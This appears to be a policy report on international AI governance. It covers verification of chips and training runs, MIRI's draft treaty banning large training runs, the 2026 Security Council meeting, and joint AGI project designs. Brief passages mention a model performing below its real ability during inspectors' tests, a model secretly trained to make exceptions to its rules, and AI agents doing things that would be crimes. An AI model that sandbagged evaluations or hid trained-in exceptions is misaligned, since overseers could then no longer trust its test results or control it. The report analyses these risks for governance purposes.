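| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi (a vaccine partnership), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading a technology that people can misuse |
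| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety staff away from those companies |

An "IAEA for AI" would be a governance organisation. Ho and colleagues compare it to three existing bodies, which work quite differently from one another. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators and leaves them to inspect the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there.

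An AI body on the aviation model would check whether each government regulates its developers properly. Its staff might never need to see a company's model weights, so governments would probably accept it more easily. It would be little use against a government running its own secret AI project, which would call for nuclear-style inspectors. Ho and colleagues expected such monitoring to be very difficult between rival powers, though they thought safety might be a shared interest.

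The UN already has a body similar to the commission. In 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but doesn't prescribe policy.

### What inspectors would check

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. AI inspectors would have to piece together what a developer is doing from several kinds of evidence.

- Chip ownership. Owners would tell a regulator which AI chips they have and where, an arrangement that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a chip registry. Inspectors could compare it with manufacturers' sales records.
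- Data centres. Inspectors would visit the buildings, count the chips and look for signs of undeclared ones, such as unexplained electricity use.
- Training runs. A developer would declare what it trained, on what data and with how much computation. Inspectors could repeat part of the work and see whether they got the same result.
- Evaluation results. Inspectors would test finished models for dangerous abilities or watch the developer do it.

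None of these checks is enough alone. A registry lists only declared chips, and counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. A training record shows how much computation went into a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Tests measure the danger more directly, but inspectors must be sure that the developer gave them its best model and that the model didn't perform below its real ability.

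### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its researchers have drafted a complete treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They acknowledge that no political will exists for it yet.

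The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the details, and either country could veto its decisions.

The core of the treaty is a set of limits on training compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
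| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, if the developer is retraining a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and was already available for anyone to download in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

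The treaty measures chips in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models under supervision. They would have to update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only in front of inspectors.

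Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections. Members wouldn't normally sell AI chips to non-members, which would give other countries a reason to join.

Limits on chips wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

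Members would rely heavily on their own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. They could also ask for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues borrowed this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but made it much weaker by requiring the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block any inspection on their own territory.

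If a country kept breaking the rules, the others would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They would have to announce what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and the Council would review whether the attack was justified. All these measures could also be used against countries outside the treaty.

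Leaving the proposed treaty would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give a year's notice, instead of three months, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face protective actions if it then tried to build superintelligence. This is a sensible response to North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and kept the technology. But a country that leaves in order to build superintelligence is unlikely to hand over its chips voluntarily, so the clause depends on the threat of force.

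### How long would a small cluster need?

An owner of exactly 16 H100s wouldn't have to register them. How long such a cluster would take to reach the ban depends on how many useful operations each chip performs:

time = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at half the maximum speed, which gives two years. Their figures for larger clusters show why size matters so much:

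| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Most useful ways to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, sales records, compulsory reporting |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites, sales records, compulsory reporting |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Inspections, compulsory reporting, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Compulsory reporting, watching the black market |

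A cluster of 16 chips draws about 11 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car, so satellites would not detect it. The authors expect the smallest registrable clusters to take until the second year to register, which is hard to reconcile with their 120-day deadline.

A hidden cluster that slightly exceeded the limit would produce something like the models of 2024 or 2025, not a superintelligence. If superintelligence took 10^27 operations with current methods, a hundred hidden chips would need 320 years, and 10,000 would need more than three years, during which somebody would probably spot the building. The low limit therefore leaves a large margin for small-scale cheating.

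Better methods would use up that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, two H100s could do the work of 16 after two years, and after just over six years, 10^24 operations would achieve what 10^27 do now. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, so the rest of the treaty depends on them.

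### What chip checks can and cannot detect

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tracing random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Sampling detects large diversions much more reliably than small ones. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the country moves only 100, the chance falls to 3%, and inspectors would need to ask for about 30,000 chips to raise it back to 95%. On MIRI's figures, those 100 missing chips could reach the banned level in four months.

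A sample also can't include chips that nobody recorded. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two independent sets of instruments outside the chips, which would catch some violations even if the owner had tampered with the chips. Network taps would record the data passing between machines, and other sensors would measure quantities such as electricity use. If a company were secretly training a model alongside its declared work, the declared work might run suspiciously slowly, or the chips might use more power than the declared work required.

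Inspectors could also make large-scale training difficult. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one, so slow cables between them would hinder training but still let a company serve its customers. Another idea is to make chips that are good only for running models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that current designs would not be enough, since engineers could probably adapt them for training.

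Chips could eventually report on their own use, so inspectors wouldn't have to be on site all the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

Some gaps would remain even with better instruments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether somebody could use ordinary processors or gaming graphics cards to break an agreement. Training has also become harder to distinguish from use, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training time generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

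The most serious gap may be in monitoring how people use finished models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that if this changed, inspectors would have to check how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be harder and more intrusive. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading developers, so a treaty signed today would probably need checks on use from the start.

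### Objections to a ban

Under a ban, people could go on using existing models, and the exceptions would allow some specialised ones, but the world would give up the discoveries that stronger general models might lead to. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how much danger it would remove. Suppose stronger AI would save three million lives a year and the ban lasted 20 years. Then 60 million people would die who could have been saved, about 0.7% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

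Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable. By this reckoning, a ban that removed a tenth of that risk, or one percentage point, would be just about worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject the ban even if it would eliminate that risk. Counting future generations strengthens the case for a ban, since extinction would prevent them from existing. People who agree on the value of AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the treaty because they estimate the risk of extinction differently.

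A second problem is that officials can't easily verify a ban on research. Large training runs need buildings full of chips, but a better algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard. The paper argues that few people can do this work. It estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. It argues that most would obey a law, and that a large secret team would risk exposure by a defector. This is persuasive for research on today's kind of AI, which needs many experiments on many chips. It is less persuasive for a small group trying a different approach on ordinary computers, as the paper admits. Even a large team might go unnoticed in a closed country, as Biopreparat showed.

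Many people will object most to the threat of force. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a country that suffers an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. The draft argues that governments already use force against weapons programmes, whatever the treaties say, and that stating the conditions openly should deter violations and prevent abuse. This may deter a small country. But bombing data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so nobody would believe the threat and it wouldn't deter either country.

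Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those attacks also caused inspectors to lose access to the country's uranium. As in Iran, accurate information given to inspectors would also be useful to an attacker, who could use a register of data centres to find targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because governments could quickly disable the chips of a country that broke the rules. But a government that feared an attack might see it as a reason not to register its data centres.

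Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Supporters reply that superintelligence would be worse, because the few people who controlled it could gain unrivalled power. This argument holds only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without the treaty. The treaty would also give two governments power over everyone else's computing, and those governments could amend the treaty without the other members' consent.

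Some people would prefer to stop later, when the danger is clearer. The authors respond that by then there will be more chips to find, and perhaps secret government data centres, and that a dangerous model may already exist, leaving officials to control its use. This is probably their best argument for preparing early, though it supports registering chips now more clearly than it supports banning training now.

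### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security on September 23, 2026, during its presidency of the Council. Stanciuc describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

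Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told ambassadors that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected AI companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down and called for licensing of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

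Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of three company heads who also spoke, said that labs in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). According to Xinhua, he asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing news of threats. These measures are weaker than the inspections and restrictions that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023.

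Dario Amodei of Anthropic made three proposals:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments;
- common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of incidents that affect global security.

The ban would be easy to sign but would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing such weapons by any means. The convention lacks verification, which would also be difficult under Amodei's second proposal.

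Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about a few companies and countries having powerful AI while others did not. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also said Hugging Face had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese model, which had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones (Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026)). This complicates the case for restrictions, since attackers and defenders may need the same abilities.

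The permanent members disagreed about whether any international institution should have authority over AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports four of their positions, and Xinhua's Chinese-language account adds Russia's.

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| France | The world must regulate AI as it did the atom, with rules and a governance mechanism agreed under the UN |
| Britain | One set of global standards, which it will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027 |
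| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure |
| China | Every country should choose its own AI technology; states should promote open-source models and avoid forming exclusive groups |
| Russia | National governments should decide how humans control AI, and any international dialogue should work by consensus |

The United States had taken this position before. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In February 2026 he said in New Delhi that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reports.

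China's support for open-source models is also hard to combine with an inspectorate, because the inspectorate would have no control over published copies. An agency that relied on the Security Council for enforcement, as the IAEA does, would have little power over the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, because both have a veto.

### Diplomacy since the meeting

France has continued to press for a new institution. Two days after the Council met, President Emmanuel Macron called for an "international organisation" for AI (Noovo Info's *IA* (2026)). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 9, reaffirmed a common responsibility to build AI that is safe and widely available. Later that month, Guterres urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer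 en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). That would be very fast. Even with US support, the IAEA took three and a half years to open after Eisenhower proposed it.

Britain is trying a less formal approach. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries in the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. It doesn't need a treaty or a new agency, which may help, since a G20 text from 2026, when the United States held the presidency, discourages new AI agencies. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could weaken the independent checks, which are the part closest to inspection.

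The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

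These talks are closer to the MIRI plan than the UN debate is, because they involve the two governments that would run the plan's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by secure channels between officials and confidential yearly reports on each side's most important AI systems and data centres. The incident channel could grow into such an exchange, giving each government some practice in checking the other's claims before either had to limit its AI training.

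## Proposals for a jointly owned AI project

Inspecting a rival's AI work is difficult partly because the rival has good reasons to hide it. Some researchers think governments or investors should instead build the most powerful AI together and share control and profits. The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946, would have done much the same for atomic energy. The modern proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as skilled people.

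A joint project could also allow a ban to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one condition for ending MIRI's proposed treaty is the creation of a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

### Why a monopoly might be what remains

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) arrive at the idea of an international monopoly largely by finding problems with the alternatives.

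One alternative is non-proliferation, in which a few countries keep the technology and stop it from spreading. This has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, partly because extra bombs are of little use to a country that can already retaliate after any attack. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore agree to limit their arsenals. But if every improvement in AI brings a further military advantage, the countries that have it will keep taking risks to stay ahead. Non-proliferation would then reduce the number of countries taking these risks without making any of them more careful.

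Another alternative is to limit AI development and verify the limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that they couldn't replace with another. The nuclear powers could give up biological weapons because they still had nuclear ones. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look workable.

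A monopoly would make inspection easier, because inspectors would only have to find large collections of chips outside the project, not work out whether a country's training runs were permitted. The consultants of 1946 preferred ownership to inspection for much the same reason.

This shows that a monopoly would solve a problem, but not that anyone would agree to it. A government that refuses inspectors because it fears for its secrets is unlikely to hand over the whole technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the possibility that one country gets so far ahead that it dominates all the others. This may be the more likely result if non-proliferation and verified limits fail. The researchers think it is too early to tell which form of international governance is most feasible.

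### One laboratory and a moratorium elsewhere

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only the consortium could train the most advanced models. Member states would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than about 10^24 operations, the limit MIRI's researchers also chose two years later. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track how much computing their customers use. They would miss a company or an army training a model in its own data centre, so members would also have to track AI chips and control their export.

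The consortium would first try to build systems that it could prove safe and that performed as well as existing models. It would build stronger ones only if this worked, and otherwise wait for a scientific breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow systems for problems such as curing cancer. Sharing the results would cost almost nothing, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would share the income.

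Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside and give no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, says world leaders and AI experts would determine when a new step is safe and beneficial. Some of them would surely disagree. A monopoly needs a way to settle disagreements more than most institutions do, because a member that loses a vote can't build its own system.

### What CERN shows

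CERN, the European physics laboratory, has run particle accelerators near Geneva since the 1950s. European governments founded it because large accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes CERN's success partly to a treaty, independence from industry and individual governments, and purely public funding. Each member country appoints a scientific and a political delegate to CERN's governing council.

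CERN is good evidence that governments can jointly fund an expensive laboratory for seventy years and mostly let scientists run it. It is much weaker evidence that they could do the same with an AGI project. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results available, so it has few secrets to protect. It has also never had a monopoly, since the United States and the Soviet Union built their own accelerators. A laboratory with a dangerous AI model couldn't safely give it away to everyone, as CERN did with the World Wide Web, which one of its researchers invented in 1989.

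People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different things. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) applies it to ICAIN, a network that pools computing power, data and talent. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the phrase often means a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. The Next Web (2024) reported that in July 2024 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to pool Europe's AI resources as CERN had done for physics.

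*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) is the most detailed European plan. The founders would be the EU, the other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each country would send a political representative to a board, with votes weighted partly by how much the country had invested. The board would decide major questions by a weighted supermajority, and a director would run the laboratory day to day.

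The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so the laboratory might struggle to reach the frontier. Petropoulos and colleagues answer that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with fewer resources. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports the general idea but thinks its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. The European plan is detailed, but it gives American developers little reason to take part.

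### How Intelsat worked

Communications satellites may be a closer comparison, because they were commercially valuable as well as strategically important. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, covers their history.

In the early 1960s the United States led in satellite communications and could have built a global network alone. It wanted a shared one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. A 1962 law set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members invested capital and received a return, satellite service and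 access to technical information.

Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, so it had to persuade some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so they could then help the United States override a European veto.

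Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, and its network covered the world by 1969. The United States had won early control by promising to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technological lead to be smaller. New agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT over several years, and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Competition grew, and members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

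Intelsat shows that a country with a large lead will sometimes share control if it gains something in return. But armed forces built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat never had to share the most sensitive military technology. A single AGI system might be useful for both civilian and military work, which would make it much harder to keep the military technology separate.

### Intelsat for AGI

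Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. It is tentative and says that many of its details are probably wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop AGI. China could join later as a non-founding member.

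The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% in total. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

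The founders' consent matters because the United States could reach a two-thirds majority alone. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. The draft treaty text at the end of the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote, which would leave the other founders with no veto in this case.

### Open Global Investment

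*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that relies on company law instead of a new international organisation. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. A single foreign country might own up to 20% of a company. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalise it.

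Bostrom compares open investment with a project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90–0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

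These figures measure ownership, but voting power could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, class A shares have one vote each and class C shares, which might go to founders, have 1,000. If the founders held 1% of all shares as class C and everyone else held class A, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

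The four designs compare as follows:

| Design | Owner | Who decides | Can others build frontier AI? | Security | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | No voting rule | Not above about 10^24 operations | An isolated, heavily guarded site | All members |
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | National representatives, with a supermajority for major decisions | Yes | Only full members get the most sensitive models | Members and businesses that use its technology |
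| Intelsat for AGI | Founding states, later members, companies | Votes by shareholding; two-thirds for major decisions | Members need approval above 10^27 operations | Split model weights and kill switches | Shareholders and countries that keep the rules |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, within the host country's law | Yes, unless governments suppress competitors | Host country's rules | Shareholders, and governments through taxes |

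### Power and theft

A body with the world's only AGI could become more powerful than any of its members. Its officials might seize control, or one member might take it over and shut out the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an international scientific body might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as a physics laboratory with a bomb design has no missiles. This argument is less reassuring for AI, since a capable system could attack computer networks without an army.

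The designs therefore try to split control. In Forethought's version, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This protects a stored copy well, but a running model is harder to protect because the chips must use the decrypted weights, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Founding governments would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over.

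If any single country could use a kill switch, it could demand concessions by threatening to stop the whole project. To avoid this, Bostrom proposes that each country regularly send the data centres a signed message, and that the centres stop if too few messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the project.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest a cruder method, putting the project somewhere that any major power could bomb. This resembles the "strategic balance" of 1946. But bombing a data centre doesn't destroy a copy of the weights that somebody has already taken.

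Theft is a serious problem for any joint project, since its staff would come from many countries and some might be spies. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, divide researchers into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed some 130,000 people, as evidence that secrets can be kept, but it is a poor example because some of those people were Soviet spies. Even so, one well-guarded laboratory may be safer than several competing companies with weaker security.

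Secrecy also conflicts with sharing. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the moratorium and share the benefits, but admit far fewer to the most advanced research. The excluded countries would have to trust a laboratory they couldn't see into, which was the problem joint ownership was supposed to solve.

### Who commands the system

Owning part of an AI project is of little use to a country if someone else controls the AI. In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) proposes making a global agency the AI's main controller, and sees both large benefits and immense challenges in doing so. The agency would still need rules about who within it can give the AI orders.

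One answer is to have some limits that a simple majority can't change. Under Forethought's draft treaty, setting the basic rules for the AI's behaviour would count as a major decision, and those rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose writing a plan in advance that adds new checks when the AI reaches certain levels of ability, so that members don't have to invent them in a crisis.

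Some legal scholars, including Cullen O'Keefe, propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders even from the people they work for. This could make a coup harder, because a leader couldn't rely on the agents to help violate the constitution. But members of an international project would first have to agree on which country's law applies. They would also need to check that nobody had secretly trained the model to make exceptions, and current tests can't guarantee that.

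Rapid AI progress would make all of this harder. Intelsat could wait 60 days to break a deadlock over a satellite launch. Bostrom expects that if AI improves very quickly, much will depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time, as in a military campaign. His design would then require close and continuous contact between the company and its host government. This would weaken the protection of foreign shareholders, which depends on the company having some independence from that government.

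In June 2026, the US government banned foreign access to two Anthropic models. Under a similar ban, foreign shareholders in a jointly owned AI company might keep their dividends, but they couldn't use the product. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

### Keeping rivals out

None of these projects would end competition just by existing. The rival to Intelsat that the Soviet Union set up in 1971 stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival AGI project could be much more dangerous, since it might skip safety work to catch up.

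Forethought's proposal is meant to discourage countries from staying out. Countries that agreed not to train models above 10^27 operations without permission would get access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it could slow down later. The larger runs would bring AGI closer and might convince China that it had to race, especially as the United States would control most of the project's decisions.

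Open Global Investment would offer rivals shares in the AI project. Bostrom admits that the shares aren't enough at present to make rivals give up their own projects, though they might make them a little less desperate to win.

The designs differ a lot in how many countries they need at the start. Open Global Investment needs only a company and its host government, and today's AI industry partly resembles this arrangement. The European laboratory needs neither the United States nor China. Forethought's project could start with nine allies, and Intelsat's history suggests that a small group can agree quickly, especially on temporary terms.

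MAGIC can deliver what it promises only if both the United States and China take part. Hausenloy and colleagues think it could grow out of national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries. But if the United States stopped and China didn't, American companies would fall behind and the consortium would have no monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls a joint project between the two countries "neither feasible nor desirable". Bostrom considers the chance that both would close their own projects in favour of a shared one "quite remote". He adds that if relations ever improved that much, one country might also be willing to stop its own project and buy shares in the other's company, which would be simpler to arrange.

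## What carries over from dual-use governance to AI

Almost everyone who proposes an institution for AI borrows from an older one. Whether the borrowing makes sense depends on why the older institution worked or failed, which is easier to judge with the cases side by side. For the AI proposals, the last column of the table gives the main weakness.

| Case | What it controls | Chokepoint | Who held the technology at the start | Timing | Who inspects | Power to stop | Main failure |
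|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 plan | Uranium, enrichment, plutonium | Uranium ore | One state | Within a year of first use | The authority that owns the plants | Ownership | Never adopted |
| IAEA and NPT | Nuclear material | Enriched uranium and plutonium | A few states | 12 years after first use (agency), 25 (treaty) | IAEA | None; reports to the Security Council | States refuse access or leave |
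| OPCW | Toxic chemicals, by purpose | Weak; some listed ingredients | Many states and a large industry | Some 80 years after first use | OPCW | None; can suspend a member's rights | Syria hid weapons for a decade |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins, by purpose | None | Several states, many laboratories | Decades after first use | Nobody | None | Secret Soviet programme |
| US rules for risky biology | Experiments | Federal grants | Universities | Before known harm, for recombinant DNA | Universities and funders | Withholding money | Little hold on private work |
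| US export controls | Goods, code and knowledge going abroad | Chip factories; none for code | American and allied companies | Usually after use began | A few BIS officers | Refusing a licence | Code spreads, chips are smuggled |
| Price-Anderson Act | Cost of reactor accidents | Reactor licences | US government | Before nuclear power spread | Regulator and insurers | Regulator only | Cap below worst-case harm |
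| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | The EU market | A few companies | After release | AI Office | Withdrawal from the market | Unclear for models in testing |
| US frontier AI oversight | Frontier models | Few developers | A few companies | After release | Officials by invitation, hired auditors | Export law, on disputed grounds | Mostly voluntary, partly secret |
| Proposed treaty ban | Training and research | AI chips | Companies in a few countries | Before superintelligence | A body led by the US and China | Bans, sanctions, force | No political will |
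| Proposed joint project | The most advanced AI itself | AI chips | Companies in a few countries | Before AGI | Member states | Votes, split weights, kill switches | Rivals may stay out |

The bodies that can stop an activity by themselves all control something that the people doing it need, such as a grant, a licence or access to a market. All of these bodies are national except the European Commission. The IAEA and the OPCW can inspect far more countries, but they depend on the Security Council for action. An AI agency modelled on them would therefore probably work better if it supplemented national regulators that can refuse a licence rather than replacing those regulators.

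Chokepoints also tend to weaken. Prospectors found more uranium, private funders pay for more biology research, and people smuggle AI chips. An institution that depends on a chokepoint needs a plan for when that chokepoint fails.

In most of these cases, the rules came after the technology was already in use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that governments could learn from the use of chemical and nuclear weapons before they wrote the main treaties, whereas rules for the most powerful AI may have to come before any such experience. On most of eight dimensions, the paper judges AI harder to control than the technologies in successful cases of arms control. It describes this assessment as qualitative and acknowledges that its estimate of the time available for AI is a guess, because that period isn't over.

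### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Much of the academic debate concerns nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on the nuclear case to give advice about AI, and kept 43 works. The review excludes works that mention the nuclear analogy without examining nuclear history or theory, that make no recommendation about AI, or that only propose extending existing law to uses such as autonomous weapons.

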